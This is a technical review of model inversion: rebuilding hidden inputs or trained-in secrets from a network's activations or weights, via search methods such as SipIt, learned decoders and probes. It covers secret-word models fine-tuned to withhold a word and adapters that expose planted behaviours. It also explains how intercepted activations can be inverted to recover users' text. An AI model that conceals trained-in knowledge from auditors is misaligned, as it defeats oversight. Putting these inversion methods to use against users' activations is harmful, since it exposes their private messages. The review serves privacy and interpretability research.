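# Recovering hidden inputs and training targets from a model's activations, and how recovery depends on the inverter's capacity

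## What is hidden, what is read out, and what counts as recovery

Model inversion is the attempt to use the numbers inside a trained neural network to recover something hidden from the observer, such as the text the network was processing or a secret it was trained to keep. When a phone runs the first part of a network and sends the resulting numbers to a server, privacy researchers want to know whether an eavesdropper could rebuild the message from them. Auditors of AI systems would like to use similar methods on models that may conceal what they learned in training.

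A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the final output closer to the desired one. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the lists passed between layers, called activations or hidden states, differ for every input.

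A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and produces one vector (a list of numbers) per token at every layer. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used in research because it is easy to run, each vector has 768 numbers, so a ten-token message yields 7,680 numbers at each layer. The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box access, where users can download the weights and inspect everything, from black-box access, where they can only send inputs and receive outputs.

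The target model is the network under inspection. The readout is whatever an observer gets from it, which may be full activations, a compressed or noisy version of them, a single score, or the weights. A reader is any second learner that the observer applies to the readout. It is called a probe if it predicts some fact about the hidden input or training target, such as its topic, and an inverter if it outputs the input or target itself. Search procedures that do the same job as an inverter without any training are also called inverters.

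### The input and the training target

An observer may want to recover the input, which is the text or image the target model was processing when it produced the activations. They may instead want the training target, which is whatever training made the model memorise, say or pursue. The training target is stored in the weights, usually across many of them, and can affect every run, while an input belongs to only one.

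Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built a simple example of a training target. They fine-tuned twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on conversations modelled on the party game Taboo, in which one player hints at a word without saying it. Each copy has its own secret word, such as "gold", "moon" or "cloud". The user in the training conversations never guesses correctly, so the secret word appears nowhere in the training data or the prompt, and the model can learn it only from the hints.

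Suppose an observer sends the "moon" model the message "Hint me" and records the activations. These depend on both the message and the weights, so they may carry information about both the hidden input and the training target. But a perfect inverter for inputs would return only "Hint me", which doesn't reveal "moon". *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) relies on this when it uses secret-word models as a test. The text that produced the activations never contains the secret, so a reader that only reconstructs the text gets the answer wrong.

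Recovering inputs and recovering training targets also require different training data. Data for inputs are easy to collect, because anyone who can run the target model can feed it a million sentences and store each one with its activations as a training example for the inverter. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) did this with models of genetic sequences. They averaged each sequence's activations into a single vector and trained a decoder to turn the vector back into letters. For Nucleotide Transformer v2, one of the models, the average similarity between the true and recovered sequences was 0.98 at ten letters and 0.68 at a hundred. Each decoder works for only one model, and the attacker has to know which layer and averaging method produced the vectors.

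That recipe doesn't work for training targets, because one model supplies only one example. The "moon" model can produce any number of activation vectors, but the right answer for all of them is "moon", so an inverter trained on them would learn to output "moon" whatever it received. The observer needs many models with known targets.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, measured how many networks an attacker must train to reconstruct a missing training image. Their attacker knows every image in a training set except one. For each of many substitute images, the attacker trains a fresh "shadow" network on the known images plus the substitute. The attacker then trains a weight reader, a network that takes another network's weights as input, to reconstruct the substitute image each shadow network was trained on. On MNIST, a standard collection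 of handwritten digits, Balle and colleagues varied the number of shadow networks from 100 to 59,000. The attacker needed about 8,000 before the reconstructions were closer to the missing image, on average, than the nearest image the attacker already had.

Language models are much bigger, but fine-tuning them takes little enough compute for a similar approach. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned variants, each with a different hidden topic. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter (a small set of added weights) that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, and tested it on the other 100. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 682 models with eight kinds of planted behaviour, then applied their adapter to models that other people had built in other ways.

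It takes less work to train a reader on one model and hope that it generalises to others. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a verbalizer, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. All of its roughly one million training examples came from the model before fine-tuning, where the right answers are easy to obtain (for example, the tone the system prompt specifies or the tokens that come next). It still named the secret word in Taboo models more often than earlier techniques for reading activations did. Presumably this works because light fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal representations unchanged.

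### Search and learned inversion

Inverters come in two families, and image research between 2014 and 2016 produced a clear early example of each. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used search. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels so that the network's response to the noise moved towards its response to the original picture. In symbols, they looked for the image x that minimises

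‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ(x) is the network's representation of the candidate image, Φ₀ is the representation they wanted to invert, and R(x) is a penalty on images that do not look like natural ones, with λ setting its strength. From the 1,000 numbers near the end of one network they obtained five visibly different pictures, all of which the network treats as practically the same.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network on pairs of images and features instead. It needed about 5 milliseconds per image, against 6 seconds for the search. They trained it to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the output is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the given features, so its pictures are blurry wherever those images differ. It also added details that the features did not contain.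 Some of the features came from grey versions of the photographs and held no colour information, yet the inverter usually coloured grass and sky correctly because it had learned their typical colours from other photographs.

Both families are still in use. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) sort current image inverters in much the same way, into white-box methods, which often optimise each image separately, and black-box methods, which need only image-feature pairs. Learned inverters have changed the most. Newer ones generate sharp, plausible detail where the 2015 network produced a blur, which makes the pictures more useful but also makes it harder to tell which details the features support.

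Text is well suited to search because a standard language model reads from left to right, so the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c. The search runs the model on each token to find which one reproduces the first recorded activation. If it is a, the search then tries aa, ab and ac against the second activation, and continues in this way to the end of the text.

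With a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, trying the likeliest tokens first saves computation. The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) starts each position with a vector that need not correspond to any real token. It adjusts the vector step by step until the resulting activation is close to the recorded one, then looks up the nearest real tokens, runs each through the model, and keeps the first that matches. This requires the target model's weights but no training data. Anyone with the weights can also check the recovered text by running it through the model and comparing the activations. In the paper's GPT-2 experiments, the accumulated mismatch was roughly ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones. A learned inverter's output can be checked this way only if the observer can also run the target model.

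A reader's capacity is how complex a function it can learn, which usually depends on its number of parameters, depth and architecture. For example, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, begin with a purely linear decoder and then add a nonlinear part in three widths, the largest sixteen times the smallest. Training data and search effort are separate resources that are easy to confuse with capacity. Słowikowski and Majewski's search has no trained parameters, yet when they raised the limit on steps per token from 250 to 2,000, the share of ten-token prompts it recovered in full rose from roughly 14% to 84%.

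### Degrees of recovery

A reader pointed at the "moon" model could come back with several things. It might report that the model is keeping a secret, or that the secret is something in the sky. Both are properties: true facts about the hidden thing that fall short of it. It might answer "the Earth's natural satellite", which is a different string but would serve most purposes equally well. This is recovery of something equivalent, and it always needs a stated test of equivalence. For Mahendran and Vedaldi the test was whether the network responds in nearly the same way. Exact recovery means the word "moon" itself or, for an input, the original text token for token. A planted objective may have no single correct wording, so equivalence is often the most that anyone can ask for there. (Exact-match rates and softer similarity scores put numbers on these distinctions.)

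It can be hard to tell which degree a reader has reached. When Torrielli and colleagues let activation oracles answer freely, almost every wrong answer named none of the twenty candidate words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all. Answering "secret" doesn't show that an oracle had detected the property but missed the word, because the oracles often copied "secret" from the question. The researchers then had the oracles score all twenty candidates on the same activations, and this picked out the right word in a third to a half of the cases that free answering had got wrong. Without activations, no method could have been right more than one time in twenty. So the activations carried information about the word that the free-text answers understated.

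How far a property falls short of identifying the hidden word also depends on what the observer already knows. "Something in the sky" fits hundreds of English words, but if the observer has a short list on which only "moon" and "cloud" fit, it narrows the answer to those two.

Information theory gives a way to count this. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible answers have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, which for N equally likely answers is simply log₂ N. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the readout lowers that entropy. Take sixteen equally likely secret words that fall into four categories of four:

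| What the readout reveals | Mutual information with the word | Entropy left | Chance of guessing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a secret exists | 0 bits | 4 bits | 1 in 16 |
| The category | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 in 4 |
| The word | 4 bits | 0 bits | certain |

Mutual information takes no account of effort. Suppose each of the sixteen words always produces its own distinctive vector, but the vectors follow no pattern that a small probe could learn. The mutual information is still the full 4 bits, and the probe may still do no better than chance. (Usable information, a related measure, counts only what a given class of readers can extract.)

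Researchers disagree about how to interpret this gap between what a readout contains and what can be recovered from it, and four views recur. Nikolaou and colleagues hold that activations keep all the information in the prompt, since different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. Others hold that recoverability depends on the reader, and Spiridonov and colleagues accordingly present their measurements as relative to the decoder they used. A more sceptical view is that readers supply much of what they seem to recover. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a verbalizer can match a true oracle by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. The last view is that a readout can reveal one property of an input without revealing the rest. Balle and colleagues offer some support for this, since they found that noise too weak to hide whether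 an image was in the training set can still prevent its reconstruction.

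## The view that activations keep everything

The strongest claim about what activations contain comes from Nikolaou and colleagues, who argue that for almost any setting of the weights, the map from prompts to activations is injective, meaning that no two prompts produce the same vector. An injective map loses no information about the prompt, since each vector can come from only one.

This is surprising because several of the network's parts discard information. Layer normalisation subtracts each vector's average from its entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the result. Attention, which moves information between positions, takes weighted averages, and many different sets of vectors have the same average. Nikolaou and colleagues accept this but argue that a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts. The network only has to map these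 prompts to different points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and two prompts collide only if their points are identical.

### Why collisions have probability zero

The proof concerns the vector at the prompt's last token, since only that position has access to the whole text. Write r(s; θ) for this vector, where s is the prompt and θ stands for all the weights. For two different prompts s and s′, the squared distance between their vectors is

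h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The proof shows in four steps that training almost never produces weights for which this happens.

1. The network computes r from additions, multiplications, exponentials and a few other smooth operations. This makes h a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals a power series (a polynomial with infinitely many terms). A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
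2. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, the weights can simply pass the last token's own vector through the network. If they differ earlier, one attention head can look almost entirely at the first place where they differ and copy what it finds to the last position.
3. Developers start training from random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. The chance of landing on a set with no volume is zero, just as a dart with an infinitely fine point has no chance of hitting a given curve. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the chance that any pair collides is also zero.
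4. Training might still push the weights onto the collision set. A step of gradient descent moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, except on another set of measure zero, such a step can stretch or squeeze a region of weights but can't flatten it into something with no volume. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

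It is still possible to construct collisions by hand. For example, if two words in the vocabulary have identical starting vectors, swapping one for the other changes nothing downstream. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from activations to the model's output probabilities, so in principle the next-token probabilities also identify the prompt.

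The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited decimal places, but computers store only a limited number of digits. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves a similar result for every layer and states that the idealisation excludes clipping (capping the size of weights or updates) and low-precision training, which are both common.

A counting argument shows that the difference can matter. GPT-2 small's last-token vector has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it has at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible values. There are more possible 800-token prompts than that, and the model accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so some of these prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of them, however, are gibberish that nobody would type.

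### Looking for collisions in real models

The theorem also guarantees no minimum distance between the activations of different prompts. Two vectors that differ only in the 100th decimal place count as different, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models keep them usefully far apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any of the six models they tested. The closest pairs they examined in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were mostly Python snippets that were identical except for a few blank lines at the end. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion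 per model. Both tests cover only a tiny share of all possible prompts.

Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, is a harder test. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits, they still found no collisions, and the smallest distance between prompts increased. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers.

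These results are compatible because rounding the weights gives a slightly different model that still produces finely graded activations, whereas rounding the activations merges nearby vectors directly. If the rounding step is δ, each entry moves by at most δ/2, so a vector with d entries moves by at most √d·δ/2. Two vectors can therefore merge only if they started within √d·δ of each other. Von Strauss also rounded crudely, using the largest value in each layer to set a single step size for that layer, so a less crude scheme might well have produced fewer collisions.

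### Turning the theorem into an algorithm

Injectivity guarantees that only one input could have produced a given set of activations, but it doesn't provide a way to find that input. Cryptographers' one-way functions, for example, are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt finds the input by searching for it one token at a time.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of a, b and c, and each of its activations is a vector of two numbers. The hidden prompt is "ba", and the observer has recorded the vector (5, 1) at the first position and (2, 2) at the second.

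| Position | Text tried | Vector produced | Distance from the recorded vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | (1, 4) | 5 |
| 1 | b | (5, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | c | (5, 3) | 2 |
| 2 | ba | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | bb | (5, 6) | 5 |
| 2 | bc | (2, 5) | 3 |

If SipIt tries the tokens in alphabetical order, it rejects a and accepts b. It then keeps b fixed and tests the second token, where its first try, "ba", matches. Each position takes at most three tries. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the limit is T × V tries. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million tries for a 20-token prompt, whereas the number of possible 20-token prompts has 95 digits.

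SipIt also tolerates some error in the recorded vectors. In the toy example, the two closest vectors at the first position, those for b and c, are 2 apart, so an error shorter than 1 can't bring the recorded vector closer to c than to b. The general theorem guarantees exact recovery as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens. That distance depends on the model, the layer and the text so far, and the theorem guarantees only that it is greater than zero.

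Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings. It recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took about 3,890 seconds. SipIt is faster because it tries the most promising tokens first, using a gradient to work out how to change the current guess so that its activation moves closer to the recorded one. On versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered every ten-token test prompt after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

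In a test with 100-token prompts, SipIt recovered random tokens faster than English text, taking 107 seconds on average, compared with 129 for Wikipedia sentences and 146 for text like GPT-2's training data. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that activations from natural sentences lie closer together, which makes the gradient less informative.

In July 2026 Słowikowski and Majewski found a related pattern with their own gradient-based method, which chooses a token only at the end of the search for each position, whereas SipIt tests real tokens throughout. Their method failed mainly on the most common English tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. GPT-2's starting vectors for these tokens are close together, so a small error makes the search pick a neighbouring token. Names, technical terms and digits have more space around them and were easier to recover, which is a privacy concern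 because they are often the sensitive parts of a message.

Most of the errors were near misses. With their standard settings, Słowikowski and Majewski checked up to 2,000 nearby tokens at each position and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts in full. With up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many search steps, they recovered 97.5%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt was more accurate and faster than their method. It recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 18 to 31 seconds for theirs.

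The slower method's errors are easy to locate, even without the original text, because the accumulated mismatch between recovered and recorded activations stays near zero while the chosen tokens are right and jumps at the first wrong one. Słowikowski and Majewski tested only GPT-2 small and ten-token English prompts, so it isn't clear how well their search would work on longer text.

### What the theorem leaves open

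Both searches need the target model's weights and the activations at every position. An observer who intercepts everything a phone sends to a server may have those activations, but many systems store only one vector per text. The theorem implies that the last token's vector is enough in principle to recover the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for doing so to future work.

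The evidence so far suggests that it is much harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to rebuild a text from the last token's vector at the final layer. With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, the decoder got 35% of the tokens right in 16-token texts and 5% in 512-token texts.

Badger also tried an untrained network with random starting weights. The theorem applies to it as much as to a trained model, yet the decoder recovered under 5% of its 512-token texts, about the same as for small models trained to predict the next token. The decoders could recover more text from a more suitable vector. For one network design, Badger trained a model specifically to pack a text into a single vector, and a new decoder recovered 77% of the tokens.

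Badger agrees that language models are injective on any realistic set of texts, but calls a model invertible only if the inverse can be found with a reasonable amount of computing, set at about 24 hours on one H100 (a data-centre chip). That limit is a choice, and a longer search might recover more. Saying that a single vector "contains" a 512-token document is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the vector is only unique to that document or can also be used to recover it within a reasonable computing limit.

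The theorem also doesn't cover training targets, such as the secret word in a Taboo model, because it compares different prompts given to a model with fixed weights. A similar theorem for training targets would have to show that different training data always lead to different weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues don't attempt that.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner has argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning covers training data but not the activations a model computes during use. In their view, a company that stores those activations is storing the user's text and should have the same legal duties as if it had kept the text itself.

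### Does a tiny difference count?

One reply to all this is that closeness matters more than exact difference. If two prompts produce almost the same vector, the later layers will probably treat them alike, and it seems odd to say that the vector tells the model which prompt it received. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, build a method on this idea. To find out what an activation z conveys, they collect all the inputs that land near it:

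B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here f(x) is the activation that input x produces, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The activation conveys what the inputs in B have in common and has effectively dropped the details that vary among them. There are far too many possible inputs to check one by one, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to propose candidates. They then run each candidate through the original model and reject it if its activation is too far from z.

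Their clearest example is a small network that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because v appears eight times before the bar. In the first layer, the activation at the letter after the bar conveys both which letter it is and how often it appears. In the second layer, the network copies the count to the colon. Inputs that produce similar activations at the colon all have the right count but use different letters. The colon's activation therefore conveys a property of the input, the count, without conveying the input itself, and has largely dropped the letter.

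A second example shows how much this reading can differ from Nikolaou and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues trained another small network to add three-digit numbers and looked at its activation at the plus sign. For a sum that began with 982, the inputs with the closest activations began with numbers such as 986 and 985, which suggests that the activation records the first two digits. But the activations for all possible inputs were within 0.0184 of each other, below the usual threshold of 0.1. When Huang and colleagues replaced the activation with its average over many sums, the network's answers barely changed, so the network makes almost no use of this activation, even though an observer with precise measurements might still be able to read digits from it.

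The two sides are partly answering different questions. For privacy, the exact values matter because someone who has stolen the activations can magnify tiny differences with a computer. Someone who wants to know what the model is acting on should care more about differences large enough to affect its later layers.

The weakness of the closeness approach is that its results depend on the threshold. In the letter-counting network, a strict threshold at the colon gave a count of 5, a target letter of t or m, and a rough length. A looser one gave only the count and the length. With a threshold of zero, the set would contain only inputs that produce exactly the same activation, which is the case Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers. Huang and colleagues chose thresholds that gave coherent concepts, so they may have seen some concepts because they hoped to find them, but they checked their interpretations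 by swapping activations between inputs and observing the output.

In *InverseScope*, Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) extend the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters and add a measure called the feature consistency rate. To calculate it, they sample inputs whose activations are close to the original input's and count how often these share a chosen feature with it. One of their tests used unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. GPT-2 small should fill in "Mary". The rate for the missing name was highest in a few attention heads in the last three layers, the same heads that earlier research had identified by other means. Only 3.5% of their generator's samples fell outside the target neighbourhood, compared with 10.2% for InversionView's.

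Luo and colleagues had to add noise to the activations during training to stop the generator from learning to return the exact input. This rather supports Nikolaou and colleagues, since the activations evidently contained enough information to recover the exact input.

Luo and colleagues justify the closeness approach by arguing that the later layers are continuous functions, so nearby activations should lead to similar results. But a continuous function can still greatly magnify a small difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.129 halfway through. Von Strauss attributes most of this kind of growth to the vectors getting longer overall, and finds that distances relative to length stay roughly level, which mildly supports Luo and colleagues. But this measure is based on the most crowded 1% of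 prompts at each layer, not on the same pairs across layers, so it could miss particular differences that the model magnifies.

Activations can also stay far apart when the model's next word is the same. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next word was always "dog". At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, no two of the vectors were closer than 6.2, several times the smallest distance between ordinary prompts. So even judged by distance, these activations carried much more information than the model needed to predict the next word.

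### Recovery from damaged activations

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to activations, then searched for the input whose activations best matched the noisy version. They measured how far the noise moved the activations by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no correlation. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could still recover pictures within 0.1 of the originals when the noisy activations were at a distance of 0.7. They also recovered text almost perfectly from the lower layers of two language models, BERT and OPT-350m, at similar noise levels.

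In InversionView, by contrast, a shift of 0.1 could cover many different inputs. The results differ partly because Onoo and colleagues used the activations of a whole layer, which contain a lot of repetition, while Huang and colleagues usually looked at one component at one position. The direction of the shift also matters. Huang and colleagues compared the activations of real inputs, whereas random noise mostly pushes an activation towards values that no real input produces, so the original often remains the best match.

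The same geometry suggests that SipIt could tolerate more random noise than its theorem guarantees. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the error points straight at the wrong token. In 768 dimensions, only about 1/28 of a random error's length typically lies along any one direction, so the error can be much longer than half the gap before it causes a mistake. Anyone protecting activations with random noise may therefore need to add more than the theorem implies.

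Recovery did not work this well for every model or input. The accuracy of text recovered from GPT-2 was well above chance but never high. Random-pixel images failed the recovery test at every layer of VGG19. Onoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents natural images more robustly. The failure may also be due to their search method, which included a component that favours smooth, natural-looking images.

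## The view that recoverability depends on the reader

When a search fails to recover an input, as Onoo and colleagues' search did with random-pixel images, the activations may have lost the information, or the search may have been too weak to find it. Mutual information addresses only the first possibility, because it ignores how much computation recovery takes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

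### Usable information

Xu and colleagues propose measuring how much a readout helps a stated class of readers. Let Z be the readout and Y what the observer wants to know, which may be a property or the hidden input itself. V is the class of readers the observer may use, such as all linear probes or all networks of a certain size. Each reader f in V takes a readout z and assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its loss is −log₂ f[z](y), where y is the right answer. The loss is 0 bits if the reader assigns y a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits for 1/4.

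The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that readers in the class can reach or get arbitrarily close to:

H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[z](y)]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that see no readout. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference between the two:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Every class must include readers that ignore the readout and always give the same probabilities. Usable information therefore can't be negative, because a reader that can't use z can still make the best guess available without it.

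If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem concerns only this unrestricted case, so it doesn't conflict with the view that recovery depends on the reader. Adding readers to V never lowers usable information and can raise it up to the limit set by mutual information, provided that even the smallest class can match the overall frequencies of the answers.

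Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, found a similar dependence when they compared layers of image classifiers. They measured how well one layer's activations could predict another's, using only rotations, then rotations with rescaling, then any linear map plus a constant. Across thousands of pairs of layers, measured similarity rose each time they allowed more flexible maps, so two layers can look nearly identical to a more flexible reader even if they look different to a restricted one.

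Researchers estimate usable information by training a reader and measuring its loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. A bigger class of readers can extract more information in principle, but the bound is looser for more complex classes, so their estimates need more data to be reliable.

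### How computation creates usable information

Suppose the readout is two fair coin tosses, a and b, each recorded as 0 or 1. The observer wants their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Without the readout, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the exclusive-or. Knowing both tosses removes all of it, so the mutual information between the readout and the exclusive-or is 1 bit.

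A linear reader computes a score, w₁a + w₂b + c, and converts it into a probability that the answer is 1, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. For the matching tosses, (0,0) and (1,1), the scores are c and w₁ + w₂ + c. For the differing tosses they are w₁ + c and w₂ + c. Both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the reader can't score the differing tosses higher on average than the matching ones. The best it can do is to answer "50%" every time, which costs 1 bit. Its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. (It could get three of the four cases right by predicting 1 whenever either toss is 1, but the penalty for being confidently wrong about the fourth would cancel the gain.)

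A reader with two hidden units can recover the full bit. The first unit computes max(0, a + b) and the second computes max(0, a + b − 1). Subtracting twice the second from the first gives the exclusive-or.

Now suppose a later layer of the target model computes the exclusive-or and stores it as one of its activations. A linear reader can recover it from that layer.

| Readout | Mutual information with the exclusive-or | Usable by a linear reader | Usable with two hidden units |
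|---|---|---|---|
| One toss | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Both tosses | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The later layer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The later layer has added no mutual information, because the data processing inequality says that no computation on a readout can increase its mutual information with anything else. But the layer has done the step that the linear reader couldn't do, and in that sense computation creates usable information. Decryption is a more dramatic case, since a decrypted message contains nothing that wasn't in the encrypted one.

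Trained networks show the same effect. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found that linear probes separated the classes better at each deeper layer. They attribute this to the last layer, where training requires the classes to be linearly separable.

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on a task equivalent to an exclusive-or. The input describes a checkerboard that is mostly red or mostly green, and a red and a green target placed at random on the left and right. The network has to choose the side whose target matches the checkerboard's main colour. After training, a small decoder could extract roughly 1 bit of information about the direction from the last layer and roughly 0 bits about the colour, even though the network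 needed the colour to work out the direction. But networks that had first learned to report the colour still had some usable colour information at the end of training.

### Injective but infeasible to invert

Mutual information is symmetric, but usable information depends on which variable is predicted from which, so its formula contains an arrow. Y may be easy to predict from Z even when Z is very hard to predict from Y.

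Multiplying two primes is a familiar example of a map that is injective but hard to invert. The product determines the pair of primes (smaller one first), because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and for primes with many hundreds of digits no known method is practical on an ordinary computer.

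Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is quick to compute but every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces a given output. (A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to prediction, using a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings. An observer with unlimited computing power needs exactly as many bits to predict the input and then the output as to predict them in the opposite order. A polynomial-time observer needs more bits when it starts with the output, by a margin that grows faster than log n. This guarantee is modest and doesn't establish how many of the input's n bits such an observer could still recover.

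Finzi and colleagues also tested rule 30 with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Rule 30 updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Each step sets every cell to left XOR (cell OR right), where left and right are the values of its neighbours. A transformer could learn to predict the row after eight steps from the starting row with the lowest possible loss. When it had to predict the starting row from the final one, its loss stayed above the theoretical minimum.

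It is unclear how far any of this applies to activations. Cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and rule 30 is only conjectured to be one. Finzi and colleagues picked rule 30 because it seems hard to reverse, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces maps like that. SipIt's quick recoveries suggest that the map is easy to invert when the observer has the weights and the activations at every position, at least for the models and prompts tested. Badger's poor results with a single vector per text could mean that the map is hard to invert, or that the decoders were too small or had too little training.

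### How strong should a probe be?

Researchers who used probes to study language models were arguing about how powerful a probe should be before anyone had defined usable information. A typical experiment trains a probe to label each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the model's activations for that word. If the probe succeeds, the activations may encode grammar, or the probe may have learned the grammar from its training examples.

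Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, favour probes that can't easily learn the task themselves. They point out that if activations are a lossless encoding of the text, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones.

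| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The largest of these probes gains only 0.1 points on the real task but is much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Researchers still use selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports it for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property.

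Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, then any probe gives a lower bound:

I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average loss)

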